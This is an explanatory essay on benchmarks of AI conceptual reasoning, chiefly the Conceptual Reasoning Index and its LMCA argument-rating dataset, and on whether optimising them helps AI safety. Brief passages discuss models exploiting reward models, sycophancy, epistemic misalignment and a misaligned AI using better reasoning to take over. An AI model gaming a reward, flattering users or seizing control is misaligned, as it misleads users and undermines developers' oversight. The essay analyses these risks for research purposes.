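# Benchmarks of AI reasoning quality as targets for training: what raising the score can and cannot produce

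## What a benchmark measures, and the ways a model can be improved against it

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Developers of large language models (systems such as ChatGPT or Claude, which learn to write from very large amounts of text) publish benchmark scores with their releases, and the scores influence what they work on next. Many benchmarks cover skills with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Others cover qualities that are harder to check, such as judging whether an argument is sound, stating how sure one is, and telling the truth. Some researchers build benchmarks of these qualities hoping that developers will treat higher scores as a target and that models will reason better as a result. Whether reasoning improves depends a good deal on how developers raise the score.

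### The parts of a benchmark

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) introduces LMCA, which serves as a running example here. The dataset contains argumentative texts, objections to those texts, and expert ratings of the objections, assigned by hand on a scale from 0 to 1. Language models rate the same objections, and a model scores well if its ratings agree with the expert ratings.

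One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This objection fails because a report of what somebody believes is not a moral claim. Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better objection is that the hidden "ought" is in the other premise, because if all her beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

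A benchmark's construct is the quality its builders want to measure, here good judgement of arguments. Nobody can observe the construct directly, so the score serves as a proxy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, treats each benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the construct. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of it.

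In the running example, the proxy can differ from the construct for several reasons. The expert may be wrong or have personal tastes, and one person (Emery Cooper) rated nearly all the objections. The texts may be a poor sample of arguments in general. One of the dataset's two scoring rules also ignores everything about the model's ratings except their order. It compares pairs of objections to the same text and gives no penalty if the model puts them in the expert's order. Otherwise, the penalty is proportional to the gap between the expert's two ratings. A model that gave the failed objection 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would receive no penalty on that pair, despite badly misjudging the failed objection. The other rule, a weighted average of the absolute errors, would penalize that mistake.

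A held-out set consists of items that developers use neither to train a model nor to choose between versions of it. Separating training data from test data has been a convention in AI since the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA adopted the practice, as Kearns recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The held-out items are a sample of a much larger set of possible items, so a model that does well on them without having trained on them has presumably learned something that applies to the rest. But if the whole collection has a quirk, the held-out part has it too. Cooper and colleagues warn of one in their own data, where the model-written objections are disproportionately weak and the long objections they wrote themselves are almost always strong. They suspect that a model could do well "in meaningless ways" by picking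 up on such differences.

Some tasks, such as writing an objection, have no answer key, so each new output has to be scored individually. Benchmark builders sometimes use a judge model for this, which is a model that scores another model's output. Bean and colleagues found judge models in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of its test in which one model writes a new objection and another rates it using the rubric and the expert-rated objections to the same text. Judge models also supply scores used in training, as Singh, Xu and colleagues point out in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026). If the same judge is used for both training and evaluation, its mistakes affect what the model learns, and the evaluation does not detect them.

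### Three uses of the same test

A researcher can use the test purely as a measurement. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), researchers ran the objection test on models trained for a different purpose, so the score could only show a side effect of that training. Even this use takes some care. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's responses reached the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) in the middle of their reasoning, so the researchers had to rerun the model with four times the limit on a smaller set of objections.

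Cooper and colleagues published their index in August 2026 because they want models to improve at conceptual reasoning, and they think this requires measuring it. Conceptual reasoning is reasoning by argument on questions with no accessible true answer and no agreed method of settling them. A developer who takes up their goal will climb the benchmark, which means repeatedly changing the model, its training or its prompts and keeping whatever raises the score. Even if no item enters the training data, the items used to make these decisions influence the model and so are no longer held out.

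A benchmark score shapes a model most directly when it serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a program or another model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. No one has to supply an example answer for the model to copy. *J1* converts a range of judgement tasks into a format with checkable verdicts and rewards models for judging correctly. One could train on the objection test in much the same way, rewarding agreement with the expert. Any weakness in the scoring rule would then affect every update, whereas a person improving the score by hand might notice it.

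### How a score goes up

The most direct way to improve a model against a benchmark is to train it on the benchmark's own items, usually by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and continues its training on a smaller set of examples with the desired outputs. For each example, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the desired output more probable. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on part of the expert ratings and tested it on objections they had kept out of the training data. They repeated this with five different divisions of the data, and the fine-tuned model outperformed the original every time.

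A model can memorize its training items, so a high score on them would have meant little. The gain on held-out objections shows that the model learned something the ratings have in common. That could be good judgement, one rater's taste, or the look of weak machine-written prose. A held-out score alone cannot distinguish these, so the researchers also tested the model on reworded objections. The model learned to output a single digit, but whether it would also write better objections depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those it trained on.

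A developer can also train on material that resembles the benchmark items without training on the items themselves. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment on this. The researchers, then at Apple, took example questions from ten standard benchmarks, ranked web documents by their similarity to those questions, and kept the top tenth of the text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The resulting model averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks, against 64.8% for a model trained on text from a strong general-purpose filter. On 39 other benchmarks it did worse, with 44.2% against 46.3%. Leakage does not explain the gain, because selecting text by similarity to the test questions instead of the training questions made almost no difference.

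The loss on other benchmarks depended on how narrow the target was. In smaller runs, a model targeted only at a test of physical common sense scored 27% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. A model targeted at MMLU scored 53%. When the researchers targeted the 39 varied benchmarks instead, the full-size model scored 65.0% on the ten benchmarks that weren't targeted, about the same as with the general-purpose filter. A higher score after training on data similar to a benchmark is therefore good evidence of improvement on similar tasks, and the more varied the targeted tasks are, the better the evidence of improvement in the broader ability being measured.

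It takes work to make training material that is similar to a benchmark's test questions but doesn't duplicate them. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), researchers made training material from one part of a health benchmark and kept its hard part for testing. To check for duplicates, they looked for pairs of training and test items in which both the question and the grading criteria were similar, since shared grading templates alone would not have shown that two items were the same.

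The expert ratings can also be used to train a reward model, which learns to predict the rating a new output would get and can then score any number of new outputs during training. However, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, argue that judge and reward models do reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons, and that this makes them generalise less well when they are used in training. In the Aunt Dahlia case, a reward model might mark down the failed objection because it is short. A model trained on its scores would then learn to write longer objections, and its reward would rise. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a reward model as the natural next step and expects exploitation of its weaknesses to be a major problem. A rise in reward is weak evidence about the construct until someone checks it against ratings that were not used in the training.

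Less directly, a developer can use the score to choose among checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different moments of training), prompts or whole training methods. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an example. The company tried a range of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question, and reported the highest result in each area. This made sense because Meta wanted to find out how dangerous the model could be and needed to avoid an underestimate. As evidence of improvement, the same number would overstate the model's ability, since the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. Selection can still find a real gain. Cooper and colleagues prevented some of the failures by putting worked examples in the prompt, which got models to reason more thoroughly, although a better prompt draws out ability the model already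 had. Retesting the selected option on new items shows how much of the gain remains.

A laboratory might instead put more effort into the skill by hiring philosophers, commissioning expert data and designing new training tasks. The builders of a target benchmark most want this response, and a gain from it would matter a great deal, provided the effort was not fitted to the test's format. There are signs that such effort could produce gains. Cooper and colleagues note that current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, which favours skills that are easy to verify. In their earlier experiments, with models up to August 2025, extended "thinking" before the answer made little difference to how well models rated objections. Their best guess was that training on mathematics and code had not carried over. The finding may not hold for newer models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning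 Judge* reports a small comparison with a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, in which ranking error was 0.050 with written-out reasoning and 0.065 without.

Scores also rise when nobody is trying to raise them, because models grow, training data improve, and most abilities improve together. Kearns finds that model size predicts benchmark results so strongly that standard statistical methods for extracting separate abilities from those results tend to recover size instead. The objection test fits this pattern, since newer and larger models from the same company generally do better on it. These models may really be better at judging arguments, but the benchmark did not cause the gain, and the gain is not a sign of differential progress, which means improvement in a protective skill beyond what general progress would have brought.

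Finally, test items can leak into training data by accident, and a gain from memorising them is no evidence of improvement in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Developers can search for overlap between the two sets. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for paraphrases as well as copies.

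An outsider usually sees only the score, and several routes may have contributed to it at once. If a model gains five points on the objection test, the developer may know that it bought expert ratings, or that it changed only the model's size. The public generally does not know this, so it can draw only much weaker conclusions from the gain.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The objection test is a capability benchmark, which measures what a model can do at its best, while a propensity benchmark measures what it tends to do when other responses are possible. A model could rate objections accurately in a test and still praise a user's bad argument in conversation because its training had rewarded agreeableness.

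One dataset can contain both sorts of question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of decision theory with 407 questions that have objectively correct answers and 130 that probe attitudes. The attitude questions include Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. Philosophers have long disagreed about the answer. Cooper and colleagues count only the 407 in their index. A higher score on those is better, but it is not obvious which change in attitude would be an improvement, so the attitude questions make a poor target.

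Neither sort of benchmark is inherently about safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, defines AI safety as work to prevent or mitigate harm from AI systems. By that definition, a high score for breaking into computers is a warning, because the skill can cause harm, while a high score for judging arguments about AI risk is welcome, because that skill might help people prevent harm, especially if models acquire it before the dangerous skills. A propensity matters when the behaviour is harmful and the model has the means and opportunity to act on it. Greater capability does not guarantee safer propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity.

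A propensity score leaves out how often the occasion for a behavior arises. To estimate exposure, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by the share of such requests in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Because hateful or toxic requests are also more common in real use, the estimated exposure is about 7 queries in 100,000 for hate and 1 in 100,000 for self-harm, despite the similar refusal rates.

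## The argument for building benchmarks of reasoning quality so that developers will optimise them

People who build a benchmark of reasoning quality as a target want developers to raise the score, and they hope this will make advanced AI less dangerous. The argument has five premises:

1. AI developers improve what they can measure.
2. Models lag at reasoning without checkable answers because training lacks a good signal for it.
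3. A benchmark can supply that signal.
4. The gains carry over to real work on the risks of advanced AI.
5. The gains arrive earlier, relative to dangerous capabilities, than they would have without the benchmark.

Cooper and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, rely on all five. They expect that once models can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, AI output might far exceed what people produce unaided. Whether anyone deals with the risks in time would then depend largely on how early this happens relative to the arrival of high-risk capabilities. They hope to make it happen sooner by selectively improving the skills the work needs.

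Others defend parts of the argument. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, states the first premise as "you get what you can measure" in AI. Lukas Finnveden focuses mainly on the fifth premise in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He wants AI's ability to find out what is true to improve relative to its other abilities, and he favours benchmarks because they can inspire people to work on a skill for a long time.

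If the first or second premise is false, the builders have mostly wasted their effort. If the third or fifth is false, the benchmarks could do harm, because developers might train models to be good at something that only resembles sound reasoning, or might speed up dangerous systems along with useful ones.

### Whether developers will respond

Forethought proposes "epistemic virtue evals", a public set of tests for qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattering the user, and describes three ways they could help. Most directly, developers who want a more trustworthy model would have something to train towards. The tests could also correct developers' incentives. A company may profit more from keeping people engaged than from helping them, and might eventually try to shift their opinions subtly, as advertisers do. Tests that detect manipulation would make this harder to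 get away with. Finally, people could consult a ranking when choosing a system.

The training mechanism works only if a developer already wants better reasoning and can get suitable data. Epoch AI publishes results for LMCA, the set of rated arguments, but the dataset isn't public and researchers have to request access from Redwood. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of an early version, offered it for AI safety and related research. Restricting access helps to keep the items out of training data, but a developer without access can see only the leaderboard, not the ratings it might learn from. Anthropic's collaboration on the index and Epoch's tracking show that there is interest in the test, but not that any company has changed its training to do better on it.

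Forethought expects that most people won't look up the ranking, and hopes instead to reach journalists and other influential readers. Finnveden wonders whether specialised tests would change anyone's mind, or whether people would judge a model by how clever it seems and how it scores on other benchmarks. He still sees some value in a benchmark that no one trains on, because it could show governments and AI companies what AI advice will soon be able to do and persuade them to invest in it. This could work even if the methods behind the early results didn't carry over to later models.

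So the first premise is plausible as a claim about what developers need, but it is less informative about what they want. A company that doesn't care about careful reasoning could ignore a good test of it.

### Why reasoning by argument might lag

Cooper and colleagues support the second premise with a 2026 risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. But the agents seemed exceptionally strong on problems where it takes few resources to verify progress and try many approaches. METR based this second finding partly on public anecdotes. One would expect this pattern if feedback were the bottleneck, but it could have other causes, since such problems may also be easier in other ways.

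Training may provide the wrong signal for argument. A contributor to the discussion *Anti-slop interventions* thinks that current methods bring out convincingness, flattery and motivated thinking, and that convincingness is growing faster than truthfulness. The contributor's experience so far suggests that models that reason at length before answering do not reverse this, though many people expected them to. *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page by the research fellowship MATS on the Redwood group's plans, also raises the possibility that ordinary training worsens some of the relevant skills through sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

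Alternatively, models may already have much of the ability but not use it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* interprets its results this way. A few hundred expert ratings made the paper's model noticeably better at rating new objections, which would be surprising if it had to learn the skill from nothing. If this interpretation is right, the missing signal could be quite small, and a small team could supply it.

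### What the signal would teach

Where nobody can check the conclusions, Cooper and colleagues have experts rate individual arguments. They also test whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other, which requires no answer key. A model that assigns a higher probability to "A and B" than to A has made a mistake, whether or not A is true. But consistency can't replace good judgement, because a model's probabilities can be consistent and still wrong.

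Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* explains what could go wrong when developers optimise hard against such signals. As AI does more of the research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to improve reasoning tools quickly. But to make a tool very good, they need a way to tell what "good" is. Without one, progress may stall. Worse, the methods may be strong enough to produce a powerful tool that steers people away from the truth without their noticing, which Forethought calls epistemic misalignment.

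This can happen even if the tool has no hidden aim. In Forethought's examples, people relying on subtly wrong reasoning about digital minds might hand over the universe to machines that aren't conscious, or mistreat conscious ones.

Forethought considers automated conceptual research the most concerning case. People find it hard to tell in the moment whether a new distinction has clarified a problem or only satisfied the reader. A training process that rewarded whatever people found helpful could easily produce persuasive writing instead of true conclusions. Using an AI judge leads to a regress, because someone must then ensure that its errors shrink rather than compound as later systems learn from it.

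Forethought argued in an earlier proposal that a test can be useful without capturing epistemic virtue perfectly, and suggested changing the evaluation methods from time to time so that developers can't fit their models to one set of measures. This defence is reasonable for a test that people use to compare models, but weaker for a signal that drives long training, since Forethought expects the lack of ground truth to matter most when developers try to make a good tool excellent.

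A merely persuasive argument is also less likely to earn a high rating from careful experts than to please a user in a chat. For a validation set of roughly 50 arguments, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate each one independently, and the raters then spent seven to eight hours in discussion. But this method is slow, and Forethought points out that human judgement becomes a disproportionately large expense as the rest of the research is automated.

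Finnveden suggests testing the judges against the outcomes of forecasts about the next one to twelve months, which resolve soon enough for researchers to see which kinds of argument tend to lead to accurate predictions. Researchers could then apply what they learn to questions that won't resolve for years. He also proposes having a team try to make the AI's advice subtly misleading, to find out whether the people who receive it notice.

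This would help with predictions about AI, but less with philosophy. Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, observes that ethics never provides empirical feedback of this kind. Philosophers may agree on a view without its being right. He adds that some philosophical questions may have no objectively correct answer, so that the best an AI could do is extend human concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. On such questions, expert ratings may be the closest thing to a standard, so the choice of experts matters a good deal.

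### From a better score to better work

There is a good case for the fourth premise, because work on AI risk seems to need a lot of this kind of reasoning. Cooper gives two reasons in a forum post announcing the index. Much of the work concerns systems more capable than any human, for which there is no obvious comparison class and no clear way to build a model. People may also have to get some things right the first time, so they could not learn from failure. The benefits could be large. Finnveden writes that he would more than halve his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk.

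Even so, a model that scores well might not do the work well. Rating somebody else's objection is a small part of research, which also involves choosing the question and noticing what everyone has overlooked. A model may also have the capability, which is all the index measures, and fail to apply it. Carlsmith separates the capability to do philosophy in a human-like way from the disposition to do it, and thinks the disposition is the bigger problem. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI will probably acquire the capability by default, but that getting it to reason that way when it matters requires separate work.

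Finnveden makes a related distinction between the knowledge developers can use for their goals and the knowledge an AI can use for its own. He wants the first to be large relative to the second. Better reasoning helps with AI risk only if people can access it and have good grounds to trust the results.

### Whether general progress would swamp the gains

Finnveden sees two main reasons why a targeted improvement may stop mattering within a couple of years. One is the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that exploit more computation tend to overtake those that build in human knowledge. The other is that companies with far more money may solve the same problem better, because they have commercial reasons to improve AI agents or the use of machine-generated training data. He therefore recommends projects that use computation in place of human expertise and that companies aren't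 already keen to fund.

Hand-rated arguments do badly by the first of these standards when used as training data, because they consist of human knowledge and every new rating takes an expert's time. They do better as a test, since the ratings can stay useful while the methods for improving a model change. Finnveden's case for benchmarks depends on this durability, which may not last long here. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year, and the best model already answered 98% of their decision-theory questions correctly. They plan to add new tests and retire the saturated ones, which would preserve the index as a target but require continued expert work.

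Scores on the index had also been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, well before it was published, so most of that rise can't be a response to the public index. The benchmark's contribution would be any improvement beyond that trend.

The usual reply is that an early gain can matter even if it would have happened eventually. Forethought argues that when AI progress is fast, the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a lot, so it may be worth investing in useful applications before they become trivially cheap. Carlsmith accepts that timing could matter for the same reason, particularly for the earlier systems that people use to do safety research. Forethought's *AI tools for existential security* adds that if curated datasets are ready in advance, developers can enable a beneficial skill as soon as the underlying models can support it. One organisation can often do this by itself.

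This is a good reply to the claim that temporary gains are worthless, but it doesn't establish how much sooner the skill would arrive. If the expert data brings the skill forward by three weeks, little risk research seems likely to depend on it.

### Better reasoning is useful for dangerous things too

Finnveden worries that the benchmark will make too little difference. The dual-use objection is that it could do harm. An AI company has to decide which experiments to run and which explanations of a result to believe. If poor judgement is part of what holds AI agents back, as METR's findings suggest, a model with better judgement could speed up AI development as well as safety research.

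If a benchmark brings useful risk research forward by six months and dangerous capabilities forward by one month, researchers gain five months. If it brings both forward by six months, researchers gain no time relative to the danger, and everyone has six months less to prepare in other ways.

WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* notes that the reasoning ability that helps safety researchers could also allow a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its developers', to take control. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* quotes a similar warning from Wei Dai, a writer on AI strategy, that making AI better at strategy could backfire by helping systems near human level take over if they aren't aligned. The essay agrees that alignment has to come first but still regards selective acceleration as worth considering.

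The Redwood group concedes part of the objection. It writes on the MATS page that many of the skills needed for important work, including coding and some kinds of forecasting, also cause AI risk, and that companies already improve them by default. The group responds by concentrating on skills that are good on balance and that ordinary training neglects. Finnveden gives some reasons to think such skills can be separated from the others. Building technology usually offers better empirical feedback, allows more precise mathematical models, divides more neatly into specialised parts and is less political. Understanding the world relies more on combining messy information from many fields and correcting for political bias. He allows for exceptions to all of these differences and isn't confident that favouring understanding over building would be good.

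The reply is convincing for some topics. Knowing how an agent should act when it faces a copy of itself probably does little to help a company train a larger model. The reply is less convincing for the general skill of spotting a bad argument, which is useful almost everywhere. This is a difficulty for the whole argument, which needs the gains to transfer far enough to improve real work on AI risk, but not so far that they improve AI development just as much.

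Critics have asked for a fuller explanation. WX Blog wants to see reasoning improve and grants that the people behind the Redwood project see a safety case for it, but finds no explanation of why the work would be differentially good for safety. In August 2026, Cooper promised posts "properly arguing the case". Redwood Research's front page, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, now lists one called *A basic case for accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities*. Its stated thesis is that alignment and other important work require especially strong conceptual reasoning. If this is true, alignment research has more to gain from the skill than work that needs it less. To support the fifth premise, alignment research would have to gain more than AI development in particular, and better judgement would have to have only a small effect on AI development.

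The AI company Conjecture would set a much higher standard of proof. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI should regard speeding up public progress towards general AI as plainly bad. It allowed for exceptions, but wanted far stronger evidence than people usually offer. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* explains why such evidence is hard to get. Most of the ways a project might help alignment haven't happened yet, so a researcher can argue for almost any conclusion and will be tempted to conclude that their own work does good. This applies equally to people who build a reasoning benchmark.

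Conjecture's standard seems too strict for a project that mostly draws out abilities a model already has, since this requires no larger model and probably advances the frontier only a little. The swamping and dual-use objections also weaken each other. If general progress would soon have produced the same gain in reasoning, the benchmark does little harm by producing it slightly early. The worrying case is a benchmark whose effect is both large and broad.

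### The premises that only evidence can decide

Experiments can partly answer whether a benchmark rewards good reasoning or only the appearance of it. Researchers could train a model against a judge, then have experts who did not help build the judge rate the model's new arguments without knowing which model wrote them. If the judge's scores kept rising after the experts' ratings levelled off, the model would have started to exploit the judge.

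Answering the dual-use question requires comparing how much a model improves at different kinds of work. WX Blog proposes measuring harmful reasoning qualities, such as strategic deception, alongside beneficial ones. This could show, for example, whether a model that becomes more consistent in its probabilities also becomes more deceptive or better at deceiving. Researchers could make a similar comparison between useful tasks by testing a model on problems from AI risk research and from AI development, before and after training on expert ratings, to see where it improved more.

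Timing is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe how quickly models would have improved without the benchmark. A developer could at least train two versions of a model that differ only in the new data, then measure how long its ordinary models take to catch up with the better version.

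## The Conceptual Reasoning Index: what its three tests measure

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three tests into one number, where 0 stands for random guessing and 100 for the highest possible score. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the collection of rated objections, counts for 60% of it. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) counts for 20% and measures whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent with each other. DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a multiple-choice test, counts for the remaining 20%.

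### Why LMCA uses arguments instead of conclusions

Nobody can mark a model's answer to whether utilitarianism is true, but Cooper and colleagues think people can still judge arguments about it, especially arguments that respond to a particular text. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that our moral intuitions in some cases seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. The objection from intuition challenges something more central to the theory, while the objection from infinity is harder to argue with. But the objection from infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she is only considering finite cases. A reader can judge these strengths and weaknesses without deciding whether Alice is right.

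In support, the researchers observe that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, although both sides often accept that certain arguments are important. However, the method can't always avoid judging conclusions. If a position depends on the claim that God exists and an objection simply denies it, the rater has to take a side to rate the objection's strength. The same is true when an objection describes a case and appeals to the reader's intuitions about it.

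The index uses a 2026 version of LMCA, which is larger than the version described in the September 2025 paper.

| | Paper, 2025 | Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Objections | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Objections that Emery Cooper did not rate | 5 | 16 |

The position texts range from a single line to essays of many pages. In 2025 the largest group, 168 of them, came from books, and 108 came from magazines, blogs and online forums. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, only a small minority of the items then dealt with AI safety or decision theory, the topics the builders cared about most, though they planned to add more.

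### The seven ratings

Experts rate each objection from 0 to 1 in seven ways:

- **Centrality:** how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the objection succeeds in refuting those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the objection says is true.
- **Clarity:** whether a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text adds nothing to the argument.
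- **Single issue:** whether it keeps to one point.
- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

An objection's centrality is roughly how much refuting the claim it attacks would weaken the whole position. Suppose a position claims that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either one would establish Z. The chance of Z is then 75%. Refuting X lowers it to 50%, a loss of one third, so an objection that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the extent to which the objection refutes the whole position. Raters start from this product when choosing the overall rating, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

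Three experts rated the two objections to the Aunt Dahlia argument as follows. The middle column shows Claude Opus 4's ratings of the failed objection.

| | Failed objection, experts | Failed objection, Claude Opus 4 | Better objection, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
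| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The failed objection is clear and brief, and it targets a premise that matters, because the argument would fail if the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief did contain an "ought". Opus 4 agreed with the experts on these points. It noted that the premise describes what somebody believes, but still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content". This mistake affected only its ratings for strength and correctness, and through them the overall rating.

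Some of the rubric's rules are conventions that sensible people could dispute. For example, an appeal to authority adds nothing to strength, even if most philosophers hold the view. Raters also read positions rather literally. If a text claims only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the reply that the first system elects more extreme candidates gets a centrality of 0 because the text never claimed that the system was better overall, even though someone choosing a voting system would want to hear that reply. A high LMCA score therefore partly reflects agreement with this rubric about what an objection is for. In the paper's main ranking of models, the prompt included the guidance for the overall rating but not the full rubric, so some of the models' errors may come from not knowing the conventions.

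### One rater's judgement

Emery Cooper, a researcher who works on conceptual questions, rated nearly everything. Rating an objection to a short text took her and the other raters about 5 to 15 minutes, and some ratings took more than half an hour. Except in some early cases, the raters could not see who or what had written an objection, but they could often tell when it was a language model.

Several colleagues rated parts of the dataset independently. When two people's ratings were far apart, they discussed why, and either could add a new rating if the other had noticed something they had missed. The dataset also keeps the original rating. The totals for the 2026 version imply that at least 782 of its 1,461 objections have only one rating.

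The researchers measured disagreement using the paper's second scoring rule, a weighted average of absolute errors. For a reasonably clear objection, the error in the overall rating has a weight of 0.5, and the error in centrality times strength has a weight of 0.2. Clarity and correctness have weights of 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue have 0.05 each. Opus 4's loss against Emery Cooper's ratings of the failed objection is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, where 0 is perfect agreement.

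The validation test used 52 objections, each rated by four to six people. The raters' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their ratings after discussion differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model in the paper, differed from it by 0.169. The humans therefore agreed with each other better than GPT-5 agreed with them. However, GPT-5 was only 0.042 behind the least accurate human's first ratings, and each figure has an uncertainty of up to about 0.03. The comparison also slightly favours the humans, because each person's own final rating is part of the average.

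In this test, raters who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was right could still largely agree about how strong the objection was, which supports the decision to rate arguments. Most large disagreements came from different readings of the text, and discussion usually resolved them. In three cases the raters remained more than 0.3 apart.

One of these concerned the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The objection was that it would be odd to say that a person born without legs is free to walk but a person whose government removed their legs at birth isn't. Emery Cooper gave the objection 0.35 overall, and three colleagues gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. If she had been the only rater, as with much of the dataset, a model that agreed with her colleagues would have lost points.

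She also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest model raters. This is a sensible way to find slips, but it can't find mistakes she shares with the models, and it would tend to make the models look slightly more accurate than they are.

### From ratings to a score

The 2025 paper's main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, uses only the overall rating. Suppose an expert rates three objections to the same position 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model puts the top two in the wrong order. The model's error on that pair is the gap between the expert's ratings, 0.5. Its error on the other two pairs, which it orders correctly, is 0, so the average over the three pairs is 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.167.

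A random rater gets each pair wrong half the time, so on average it loses half the gap. With the example's gaps of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, the expected loss is 0.267, and the model does a good deal better than that. Its loss is only slightly below the 0.173 that random ratings lost on average in the paper, but the example's gaps are unusually wide. The paper's figure implies an average gap of only about 0.35 across the whole dataset. GPT-5's error was 0.080, a little under half the 0.173 for random ratings.

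Ranking also uses the data inefficiently, because a position with one objection provides no pairs and a position with only bad objections provides pairs that hardly matter. The paper ranked models using 856 pairs from 255 positions.

A different score counts towards the index. Epoch AI describes it as the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the model in the example gave the 0.9 to the second objection and the 0.4 to the first, its score on those three objections would be about 23.

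The correlation doesn't change if a model adds the same amount to every rating or shrinks the gaps between ratings by the same proportion, so neither error lowers its score. A model that rated the three objections 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55 would score 100, even though the last objection is nearly worthless.

There is a good reason to allow this. The average overall rating in the 2025 dataset was a bit over 0.3, and Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a rule that gave every objection that average. A model could therefore improve its squared error a lot just by guessing how good the objections in this dataset usually are. Squared error also favors ratings that avoid the extremes. If every true rating were 0 or 1 and a model judged 80% of them correctly, it would score better by answering 0.17 and 0.83 than by answering 0 and 1.

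The disadvantage appears when someone asks a model to judge a single argument with nothing to compare it to. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't guarantee that the model can tell whether that argument is any good. The paper's absolute-error rule is more informative here than the published score.

### What a perfect LMCA score would leave unknown

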